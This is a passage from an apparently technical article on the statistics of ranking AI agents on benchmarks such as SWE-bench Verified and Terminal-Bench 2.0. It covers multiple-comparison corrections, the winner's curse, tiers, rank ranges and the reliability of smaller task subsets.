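The two drops differ by only 4 points. If the agents' changes are unrelated from task to task, that difference has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the results give no reason to think the update affected the agents differently.

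Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, warn against the same mistake in clinical trials. Some researchers test each group of patients against its own starting point, then claim that the treatments differ because only one group changed significantly. If both groups truly change by the same amount and each test has power $P$, the chance that exactly one is significant is $2P(1-P)$. This chance of finding a false difference is highest, at 50%, when $P$ is one half. Small agent benchmarks often have power near one half for drops of 10 to 15 points.

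The correct method is to compare the two drops directly. For each task, the evaluator subtracts B's change from A's, then averages the results and computes a confidence interval by resampling whole tasks. If A lost a task that B kept, that task counts as −1, and if both lost it, it counts as 0.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) compared the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, using results from another group that had rechecked the agents' passing solutions with stronger tests. These tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passes, with a median of 17.7%. At the median rate, an agent that had solved 75% of the tasks would drop by about 13 percentage points.

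The rejection rates differed between agents by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001), so the old tests had inflated some agents' scores more than others'. The real spread was only about 2 points, but neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically just 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks out of 500. Among the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied, the stronger tests reversed the order of eight.

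The repair reversed eight of 18 neighbouring pairs, but this doesn't show that it revealed the true order. When Dong and colleagues instead deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs also reversed, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. No neighbouring pair differed significantly after the repair either. The order of these neighbours was therefore mostly noise both before and after the repair, although the repair did reduce the group of agents statistically tied with the leader from 23 to five.

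The study treats the stronger tests as correct and re-examines only solutions that had passed, so agents could lose points but not gain any. OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-bench Verified tests wrongly reject valid solutions, and correcting those tests as well could change the rankings again.

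## Which places on a leaderboard are real?

A leaderboard of ten agents contains 45 pairs, so a reader who tests each pair at the 0.05 level has 45 chances of a false finding. If the agents were equally good and each test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, the reader would find 2.25 false differences on average and would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. That chance would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each agent appears in nine pairs, so one lucky agent tends to produce several false findings together. Checking a single pair repeatedly as results arrive also makes false findings more likely, but a leaderboard has this problem even if everyone looks only once.

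### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose five agents, B to F, attempt the same 50 tasks as agent A, and a developer compares each with A. The table shows how many discordant tasks each agent won and lost against A, with the exact McNemar p-value. The last three columns show p-values adjusted for the five comparisons, and an adjusted value of 0.05 or less counts as a finding.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Won and lost against A | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
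|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 41 | 12 and 1 | 0.0034 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| D | 39 | 10 and 1 | 0.0117 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| E | 39 | 11 and 2 | 0.0225 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| F | 39 | 13 and 4 | 0.0490 | 0.245 | 0.098 | 0.061 |
| B | 35 | 9 and 4 | 0.267 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Without a correction, four agents differ significantly from A. Agents D, E and F have the same score but different p-values, because they disagree with A on different numbers of tasks.

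The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. With five tests, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and only C passes. If each test has a 1% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one among the five is at most 5%, however the tests are related. Bonferroni therefore controls this chance, called the family-wise error rate. In a defence of such corrections, Frane notes that Bonferroni also limits the expected number of false findings, which is a stricter standard.

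Holm's method gives the same protection against any false finding but relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5 = 0.010. C's 0.0034 passes.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. D's 0.0117 passes.
4. Compare the next with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. E's 0.0225 fails, so stop and leave E, F and B unresolved.

With $m$ tests, the $k$-th smallest p-value has to satisfy

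$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05}{m-k+1}$$

To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose four of the five agents are really equal to A. Before its first false finding, Holm's method can have made at most one correct finding, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/4. Four tests at that threshold have at most a 5% chance of producing any false finding. Holm's method never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's for controlling the family-wise error rate is that it is easier to compute.

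The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times k/m$, which gives thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 here. It then finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and the differences with the $k$ smallest p-values count as findings. B and F fail, but E's p-value of 0.0225 is below its threshold of 0.03, so C, D and E all count as different from A.

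With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure set to a 5% false discovery rate, up to one in twenty of the differences it reports may be false on average. That is acceptable for drawing up a shortlist of promising agents, but less so for announcing that one particular agent is better. The guarantee also requires tests that are independent or positively related in a certain way, and comparisons that share an agent may not meet that condition.

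### What 45 comparisons cost

Over 45 pairs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/45, or 0.0011. When all discordant tasks favor the same agent, the exact McNemar test needs at least 11 of them to reach this threshold, since $2/2^{11}$ is 0.00098. On a 50-task benchmark, that is a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 12 for a single test at 0.05. If the weaker agent solves four tasks that the stronger one fails, the stronger one must solve 21 that the weaker one fails, compared with 13 for a single test, and the gap rises to 34 points. Holm's method starts at the same threshold, so it can't find any significant differences unless at least one pair on the leaderboard has a gap of 22 points or more.

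Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more tasks, which is less of a problem on a large benchmark. Kotawala calculates that correcting for the 45 pairs among ten agents multiplies the number of tasks needed by 2.14, so detecting a 10-point gap between A and B would take about 420 tasks instead of 196. The multiplier grows slowly with more agents. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, almost ten times as many, but the multiplier is only about 2.8.

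In Kotawala's 40 comparisons of question-answering models, a Bonferroni correction raised the number of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14. The three gaps that became unresolved were all between 2 and 15 points.

### Measuring how comparisons overlap

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which false findings never occur together. On a leaderboard they often do, because an agent that was lucky against one opponent was probably lucky against others. The max-T method estimates this overlap from the results. For ten agents it works like this:

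1. For each of the 45 pairs, divide the gap by its standard error and ignore the sign.
2. On each task, shuffle the ten results among the ten agents. Hard tasks stay hard and easy tasks stay easy, but the agents become interchangeable.
3. Recalculate all 45 values from the shuffled results and keep only the largest. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Set the threshold at the level that the largest value exceeds in 5% of the shuffles. Declare a difference for every real pair above it.
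5. Remove those pairs, find the lower threshold for the largest of the remaining values, and continue until no more pairs pass.

Step 5 makes this a "step-down" test, like Holm's. If all the agents are equal, the test produces a false finding only if the largest of the 45 values exceeds the first threshold, which happens 5% of the time.

The gain over Bonferroni is often small. With ten agents whose results are all equally correlated, the first threshold falls from 3.26 standard errors to 3.16, so about 5% fewer tasks are needed. The reduction is larger when some agents are nearly identical, such as one model in two similar scaffolds, because their comparisons with a third agent give almost the same result.

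Correcting for the number of comparisons does not account for dependence between tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. Using whole projects as the unit of analysis, with Holm's correction, reduced this to 3.5%. The same method would be much less reliable on SWE-bench Verified, which draws its tasks from only 12 projects.

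### Comparing everyone with the leader

A reader who only wants to know which agents are worse than the leader can correct for nine comparisons instead of 45 if the evaluator named that agent as the reference in advance, for example because the company already uses it. Bonferroni would then require nine discordant tasks, all in one direction, which is an 18-point gap on 50 tasks.

Identifying the leader of a finished leaderboard already involves comparing all the agents, so correcting only for later comparisons with the leader leaves some out. Dong and colleagues simulated ten equal agents and compared the best-scoring one with the other nine. When they used Holm's method to correct for only those nine comparisons, they found a false difference in 11% to 24% of simulations. A step-down max-T test over all 45 pairs kept the rate between 3% and 6%.

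A leaderboard of ten agents has only nine neighbouring pairs. But sorting places the most similar scores next to each other, so tests of neighbours rarely find a difference, even when agents further apart clearly differ.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Sorting also makes the top score misleading. Suppose ten agents all have a true success rate of 60% and attempt the same 50 tasks, with results as strongly correlated as A's and B's. On average, the best of the ten scores about 68% and the worst about 52%. Each agent's score is right on average, but the agent in first place probably had some luck. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

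*SOTA or Luck?* estimates how much of the top score is luck. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, its method draws 268 of them at random, with replacement, and ranks the agents on that sample. It then takes the sample's top agent and subtracts that agent's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The correction is the average of this difference over 5,000 samples, scaled down to match the full benchmark. The samples are smaller than the benchmark because the gaps between close agents are partly noise, and smaller samples vary enough to change the order of those agents.

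| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| τ²-bench Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| τ²-bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |

The two 50-task benchmarks need the largest corrections of the 14 in the study. The Telecom leader's score needs almost none, because the leader is clearly ahead of the others and a score that close to 100% varies little. When several agents are about equally good, halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

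On SWE-bench Verified, the correction of 0.9 points is about as large as the typical increase when a new record is set. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The study tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, choosing a winner on one half and scoring it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In simulations of SWE-bench Verified with known success rates, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The corrected score was still typically wrong by about 1.6 points, because the method removes only the average effect of luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average.

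### Tiers in place of ranks

A tier is a group of agents whose benchmark scores are statistically indistinguishable. Dong and colleagues form tiers by going down the ranking and comparing each agent with the leader of the current tier. An agent that is significantly worse starts a new tier.

In a step-down max-T test over all pairs of top-ten agents, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified form a single tier, as do the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Separate tests of the 45 pairs on each of these leaderboards, with Holm's correction, showed no significant differences. On the desktop-computer benchmark OSWorld-Verified, seven of the top ten agents have results for individual tasks, and those seven form two tiers.

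On SWE-bench Verified, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. The top ten agents span only 3.6 points, so the test would probably put them in a single tier even if their true success rates differed by 2 or 3 points. It can separate agents that are further apart, and it placed ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart in ten different tiers. In September 2024, when the top ten spanned 19.2 points, they formed three tiers.

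A reanalysis of 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 resampled whole tasks and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple comparisons. It found no significant difference in 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs, but in only 23% of all 325 pairs. On average, each agent was statistically indistinguishable from about six others. The ranking is therefore a good guide to whether an agent belongs near the top or the bottom, but a poor one to whether it is fourth or fifth.

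The reanalysis mistakenly called the unresolved 23% "statistically equivalent". To show equivalence, an evaluator has to set a margin, as for non-inferiority, and rule out larger gaps in both directions. Even if two agents like A and B had identical scores after five runs of each of 89 tasks, a true gap of about 5 points in either direction would still be plausible.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared all 435 pairs among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, 194 pairs differed significantly, and with Holm's correction 41 did. None of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries differed significantly, with or without the correction, and the smallest p-value among them was 0.545.

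Their uncorrected tests against each tier's leader produced three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 agents. The lowest agent in the top tier solved 382 tasks, only four more than the highest agent in the next tier, while agents within the top tier differ by up to 14 tasks. Such boundaries are unavoidable, because an agent in the middle can be indistinguishable from both the one above and the one below even when those two are distinguishable from each other. With Holm's correction, the same 30 agents formed two tiers of 19 and 11.

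Making the scores look further apart doesn't help distinguish neighbouring agents. Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on only the 209 tasks that some, but not all, of the top 20 had solved. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly, because a paired test ignores tasks on which both agents have the same result. On the larger SWE-bench Test set, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs did differ significantly.

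More detailed grading can separate agents without adding tasks. ALE-Bench scores agents on their performance in 40 optimisation contests. Dong and colleagues found three tiers among its top ten agents with the official score, but only one when they reduced each result to whether the agent had matched the median human. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, however, pass-or-fail grading gave four tiers and a continuous score gave three, because extreme values on some tasks made the continuous score noisier.

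### A range of possible ranks

Tiers force every agent into one group. A rank range shows directly how uncertain each agent's place is. Ameur and colleagues give a simple formula. With $K$ agents, an agent's possible ranks run from

$$1+\text{number of agents declared better} \quad\text{to}\quad K-\text{number of agents declared worse}$$

Agent A came last of the six agents in the earlier example. With Holm's correction, two of the others, C and D, were significantly better than A, and none were significantly worse. A's true rank could therefore be anywhere from third to sixth. Without the correction, four agents would count as better, and the range would shrink to fifth or sixth.

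The formula works because every correct declaration rules out some ranks. If two agents are better than A, A can't be first or second. If no declaration is false, every range contains its agent's true rank. A correction that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% across all pairs therefore gives ranges that are all correct at the same time at least 95% of the time.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses a less strict version. It applies Holm's correction separately to each agent's comparisons with all the others, splitting the 5% error allowance equally between the two directions. Each range then has at least a 95% chance of containing that agent's true rank, but the chance that all the ranges are correct can be lower. This suits a developer who cares about one agent chosen in advance, but not a reader who looks up the range of whichever agent came first, because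 that agent was probably lucky.

Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to 45 chat models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. About half of their ranges matched the "rank spread" that Arena publishes, and the rest were wider.

Another approach is to resample the tasks, rank the agents each time, and record how often each agent lands in each place. In *SOTA or Luck?*, the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the agent in third place came first in 26.4%. In at least 80% of resamples, each leader ranked between first and sixth, and each of the agents tied for ninth ranked between 5th and 21st.

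Ranges from ordinary resampling can be too narrow when agents are equally good. If two agents tie for first place, both first and second are correct ranks for each of them, but the agent that scored higher in the original results tends to rank first in the resamples too. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with tied models, ordinary bootstrap ranges contained all of a model's correct ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges based on Holm's method. The smaller samples in *SOTA or Luck?* reduce this problem.

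The size of the top tier also depends on the confidence level. *SOTA or Luck?* puts agents in the same tier if their rank ranges all share at least one place. On SWE-bench Verified, this gives a top tier of 13 agents with 80% ranges and 24 with 95% ranges. Liu and colleagues found 8 or 19 agents in the top tier, depending on the correction, and Dong and colleagues found 23. The three studies used versions of the leaderboard from different months, but most of the variation probably comes from their different rules, so a published tier is hard to interpret without its rule and error rate.

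### One planned pair or the whole table

Some researchers reject routine correction. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that reducing false findings means missing more real differences. Correction also starts from a "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains everything, which Rothman considered contrary to the basic premise of science, that nature follows regular laws. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) describes the objection by Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, as the clearest.

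*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* objects that the adjustment makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests someone ran. For example, agent D's Bonferroni-adjusted p-value against A is 0.059 with five comparisons, but would be 0.047 with four. Adding B to the table therefore makes D's lead over A non-significant, even though B's results have nothing to do with D.

Drug regulators take the opposite view of trials meant to establish whether a drug works. The FDA has published guidance on the topic, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). *FDA finalizes multiple endpoints guidance* (Eglovitch, 2022) quotes the agency's warning that false conclusions become more likely as a trial measures more outcomes, unless the analysis adjusts for their number. A company that tested a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, at a significance level of 0.05 each, would have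 about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Regulators therefore require a correction before a company can use such a result to claim that its drug works.

Frane, replying to Rothman, argues that using Bonferroni and similar corrections doesn't require believing the universal null hypothesis, that chance explains every difference. The corrections limit false findings even when chance explains only some differences. Two different agents are rarely exactly equal, but the corrections also limit the risk of declaring the wrong one better.

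Rothman's other argument, about missed differences, is stronger on small benchmarks, because requiring a 22-point gap on 50 tasks will hide most real differences. This is a good reason to use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for a shortlist, or to test fewer pairs, but it doesn't make an uncorrected search through 45 pairs reliable.

Whether a p-value needs correction depends on how the reader chose the comparison. Suppose a customer already uses agent A, and F's developer offers F as a replacement. The customer planned only this comparison, so the p-value of 0.049 needs no adjustment, however many other agents are in the table. A customer who instead looks through all five other agents for any that beat A, and notices F, should use Holm's adjusted value of 0.098, because making five comparisons gives more chances of finding a false difference.

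*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies this distinction to the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. The study gave each of the 12 software projects equal weight and required a lead of at least 2 points. With intervals designed for a single comparison planned in advance, 5 of the 45 pairs had a clear winner that didn't depend on the weighting. With intervals that had to hold for all 45 pairs at once, no pair did.

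A leaderboard's maintainers can't know which agents a reader wants to compare. If they publish every agent's result on every task, a reader who planned to compare two particular agents can test the difference directly. For other readers, they can show tiers or rank ranges that account for comparisons between all pairs of agents.

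## Does a smaller subset keep the ranking?

An evaluator who can't afford to run a whole benchmark can run a subset of its tasks, but the agents may rank in a different order. How often two agents swap places depends on the gap between their scores, the share of tasks that only one of them solves, and the number of tasks in the subset.

### The chance of a reversal

With a true gap $g$ and a share $d$ of discordant tasks, the observed gap on $N$ random tasks again has a standard error of $\sqrt{(d-g^2)/N}$. The weaker agent comes out ahead when the observed gap falls below zero, which happens with a probability of about

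$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{d-g^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For a true gap of 4 points and 20% discordant tasks, the standard error on 50 tasks is 6.3 points. Zero is then 0.64 standard errors below the true gap, and the chance of a reversal is 26%. On 500 tasks the standard error is 2.0 points and the chance is 2%.

| True gap | 50 tasks | 89 tasks | 500 tasks |
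|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 42% | 31% |
| 2 points | 38% | 34% | 16% |
| 4 points | 26% | 20% | 2% |
| 10 points | 5% | 2% | almost never |

These figures count a tie as half a reversal. With a 4-point gap and 50 tasks, the agents tie about 10% of the time and the weaker one scores higher about 21% of the time.

Ranking two agents correctly takes far fewer tasks than showing that the difference between them is statistically significant. On a 50-task benchmark where the two agents' results differ on 20% of tasks, the better agent ranks first four times in five if its true lead is 5.3 points. Its true lead must be 16.5 points for the difference to be significant that often.

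In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how often subsets of question-answering benchmarks with thousands of questions reverse the order of two models. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, none of the selection methods they tried correctly ordered two models 2 points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, did so more than 90% of the time. From about 250 questions upward, the elaborate methods had little or no advantage over random selection. Most agent benchmarks have fewer than 250 tasks in total.

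### Two measures of agreement between rankings

Studies of subsets usually summarise the agreement between two whole rankings in one number. Kendall's tau counts pairs. If two rankings of $n$ agents put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.80 means that one pair in ten is reversed. Among ten agents, that is four or five of the 45 pairs.

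Spearman's rho looks at how far each agent moves. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks, then without ties

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rho squares each agent's change in rank, so one long move counts for more than several short ones. Suppose a subset swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down a list of ten. Every agent's rank changes, yet rho is 0.94 and tau is 0.78. Rho is usually higher than tau, so a rho from one study isn't directly comparable with a tau from another.

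### Tasks that about half the agents solve

Ndzomga tested choosing the subset by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. The data came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents and 23 scaffolds, and from seven HAL benchmarks with 13 to 38 agents each.

The reasoning comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams. In its simplest form, an agent with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

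$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

One attempt at the task then provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about $\theta$. This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the task half the time. It is 0.21 at a 30% or 70% success rate and under 0.05 at 5%. Similarly, a task that 15 of 30 agents solve separates 225 of the 435 pairs of agents, while a task that only one agent solves separates 29.

Information stays above half its maximum from about 15% to 85%, but Ndzomga chose the narrower band of 30% to 70% to remove about half of the tasks. On seven of the benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

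Ndzomga tested the rule in five ways, each time choosing the tasks without the results of the agents being tested. Four of the tests left out one agent at a time, one agent at a time within a single scaffold, a random fifth of the agents, or every agent with a particular scaffold. The fifth went in date order, using the results of agents already on the leaderboard to choose tasks and then testing the next agent to arrive. The table gives the average rho with the full ranking over these tests, alongside the figure for random subsets of the same size. The number of selected tasks varied slightly with the agents left out.

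| Benchmark | Tasks used | Mid-range rule | Random subsets, average | Random subsets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| tau-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
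| CORE-Bench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.364 | −0.189 |

Without SciCode, rho ranged from 0.896 to 0.984 for new scaffolds and from 0.903 to 0.975 for later agents. The Terminal-Bench results are more convincing because that benchmark gained 51 agents and 17 new types of scaffold in the three and a half months after launch. The HAL benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, so the test there amounts to choosing tasks with one scaffold and checking them on the other.

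The worst random draws are a good reason not to rely on a single draw. An evaluator who drew 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini could have got a rho of 0.695, and one who drew 86 from Online Mind2Web could have got 0.543. But the last two columns aren't quite a fair comparison with the rule, because each worst case is the lowest of several hundred draws, while the rule's figure is an average over a few tests. The SWE-bench draw is also eight of the study's standard deviations below the random average, so it probably comes from one of the harder tests, perhaps one that ranked only five or six agents. The rule's clearest gains are in the averages for tau-bench Airline, CORE-Bench Hard and Online Mind2Web. On Terminal-Bench, it did no better than drawing tasks at random.

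Picking the easiest tasks worked almost as well as the mid-range rule, with an average rho of 0.894 against 0.910. On hard benchmarks, the two methods choose nearly the same tasks. Picking the hardest tasks gave an average rho of 0.638, since most agents fail all of them. A greedy search, which keeps adding whichever task most improves the prediction of past scores, reached 0.988 on Terminal-Bench but only 0.612 on Online Mind2Web.

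The rule failed on SciCode because only four of the 65 tasks fell within the band. Ndzomga's headline averages exclude SciCode. When fewer than 10% of tasks are in the band, Ndzomga recommends widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%.

Estimating the pass rates also requires results from earlier agents. Ndzomga suggests full runs of five to ten different agents to start, and about 15 for a stable selection. With ten earlier agents, a task that 20% of such agents can solve has a 32% chance of landing in the band by luck.

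### Fifteen tasks from each of nine benchmarks

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked how few tasks would reproduce a combined ranking across all nine HAL benchmarks. They drew the same number of tasks at random from each benchmark, averaged each model's scores over the benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full data. They repeated this 500 times for each number of tasks.

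| Tasks per benchmark | Average rho | Pairs reversed | Same top model | Average move | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 18% | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 13% | 76% | 5.1 places | 88% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 10% | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 20 | 0.954 | 8% | 91% | 3.3 places | 76% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 6% | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

The rho of 0.93 comes from 135 tasks, 15 from each of nine benchmarks, so it doesn't apply to a single benchmark with 15 tasks. Even with 135 tasks, models moved by four places on average, and the top model changed in one draw out of six.

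The rankings agree at 30 tasks per benchmark partly because the subsets include much of the full data. They contain 30 of AssistantBench's 33 tasks in HAL (91%) and 60% of each of the two 50-task benchmarks. Missing results probably increased the agreement too. Only nine of the 54 models had results on every benchmark, and a model that ran mainly on easy benchmarks gets a high average in the full data and in every subset, whatever its ability.

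The worst of the 500 draws here scored 0.870 with 15 tasks per benchmark and 0.957 with 30, much better than in Ndzomga's study. Each unlucky task has less influence on a ranking that combines nine benchmarks.

### A chosen subset of 40 tasks

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, built a benchmark of 240 tasks on eight aspects of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut or checking inherited work. They tested 19 models, some at two reasoning settings, which gave 25 entries. They also offer users a cheaper subset of 40 of the 160 public tasks, five per aspect, chosen with a greedy search for the tasks that best reproduced the full scores. The subset takes 17% as many runs as the full evaluation.

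On the 25 entries used to choose it, the subset's ranking had a tau of 0.94 with the full ranking. That figure is too high for new models, because the subset was chosen using these same results. Wu and colleagues therefore chose subsets using half of the entries and tested them on the other half, repeating this 40 times. Tau fell to 0.89, and the scores were off by 3.3 points on average. Random subsets with five tasks per aspect had a tau of 0.88 and an average error of 3.5 points, so the searched subsets were barely better than random ones.

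This result fits Ndzomga's findings better than it might seem. Drawing tasks equally from every aspect rules out the most unbalanced random subsets, and greedy search was also the method that failed on Ndzomga's harder tests. With a few dozen past results, a search has too little data to distinguish an informative task from one that fit those results by chance.

### Agents that are far apart

Almost all neighbouring agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are statistically tied, yet a subset with fewer than half of its tasks reproduces its ranking with a rho of 0.98. Both results can be true because most pairs of agents on a long leaderboard aren't neighbours. An agent that solves 70% of tasks will beat one that solves 20% on almost any subset, and a leaderboard with 101 agents has thousands of such easy comparisons.

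Reordering the top few agents on a long list barely affects rho. If a subset reversed the order of the top ten of 101 agents and left the rest in place, rho would still be 0.998 and tau 0.98. With 30 agents, reversing the top five would leave rho at 0.99.

The same subset gives a much lower correlation when the agents' scores are close. Suppose 30 agents are spaced half a point apart, spanning 14.5 points, and any two disagree on 20% of tasks. The formula for reversals implies that 50 random tasks would put about 24% of the 435 pairs in the wrong order, for a tau of about 0.52. Yauney and colleagues found the same problem among 32 similar-sized models on MMLU-Pro, where about half of the pairs were within 5 points of each other and no 25-question subset could order such pairs reliably.

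*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest subsets of computer-use tasks that kept the rank correlation (rho) at 0.95 or more for agents left out of the selection. This took 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks but 52 of the 63 in its successor, OSWorld 2.0, so a percentage that is enough for one benchmark can be too small for another. On the 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 91.6%, and Astra at a lower reasoning setting averaged 90.8% over five runs, with a spread of 1.8 points. One task is worth 2 points, so the subset can't order the leading agents even though it meets the strict 0.95 threshold.

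The mid-range rule may be especially weak for ranking the strongest agents, because it chooses tasks to suit a typical agent. In the item-response model, an agent that solves 88% of the tasks a typical agent solves half the time would solve tasks in the band 76% to 95% of the time. Most of these tasks are of little use for comparing it with another strong agent. Tasks that most agents fail would separate the two, but the rule discards them.

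Rankings in reinforcement learning can also change with the choice of environments. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for learning to act from recorded data. The strongest methods had similar overall results but did best in different environments, and even subsets of environments as large as the field's usual benchmarks gave conflicting rankings.

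For someone choosing an agent, it therefore makes more sense to judge a subset by which agent it selects. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) does this for software agents under a spending limit, checking whether the selected agent is actually affordable and statistically tied with the best affordable one. By that standard, a subset fails if it selects an agent from the middle of the list, but not if it confuses two tied leaders.

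### Agreement with a noisy ranking

All these studies treat the full benchmark's ranking as correct. But SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so it would put two agents with a true gap of 4 points in the wrong order about 26% of the time. Twenty random tasks would do so 34% of the time. The smaller set is only somewhat worse, partly because the larger one is also unreliable.

The comparison also has a built-in advantage, since the subset's results are part of the full score. Suppose every agent is equally good and every task equally hard, so that the full ranking is pure luck. Scores on $k$ of the $N$ tasks still correlate with the full scores at

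$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}$$

which is 0.63 for 20 tasks out of 50. Choosing tasks of middling difficulty raises this further, because luck varies most on those tasks. If equal agents solve 20 of the tasks half the time and the other 30 only 10% of the time, the 20 mid-range tasks carry 65% of the variance in the full score, and the correlation is 0.81. Real agents do differ, so a rho of 0.92 on SWE-bench Verified Mini isn't all luck. But the right baseline for it is well above zero.

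A fairer test compares rankings from separate tasks. Wu and colleagues kept 80 tasks private, and the ranking on these had a tau of 0.87 with the ranking on the 160 public ones. This is good agreement for entries with scores from about 19 to 82, but the order at the top changed. Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks with 78.7, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 76.9. On the private tasks, Astra led with 75.8, and Argon came third with 72.7. The margins of error were 4 to 6 points, so we can't tell from either set of tasks which model is the better teammate.

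Yauney and colleagues split their benchmarks in half and found that subsets chosen from one half reproduced the model ranking on the other half almost as well as on their own. Most halves contained thousands of questions, so the rankings the subsets were compared against were fairly precise. A 50-task agent benchmark can't provide a ranking that precise.

A subset also inherits the full benchmark's faults. Ndzomga argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores because many faults shift or stretch every agent's score without changing the order. That is true of faults that affect all agents alike, but HAL's airline grader marked one scaffold's runs as failures without checking many of them, and HAL's airline results are among those the rule reproduced well. Hardy and colleagues are more careful, writing that agreement with the full ranking shows how much information a subset retains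 but doesn't make the ranking valid.

### Why subset scores are on a different scale

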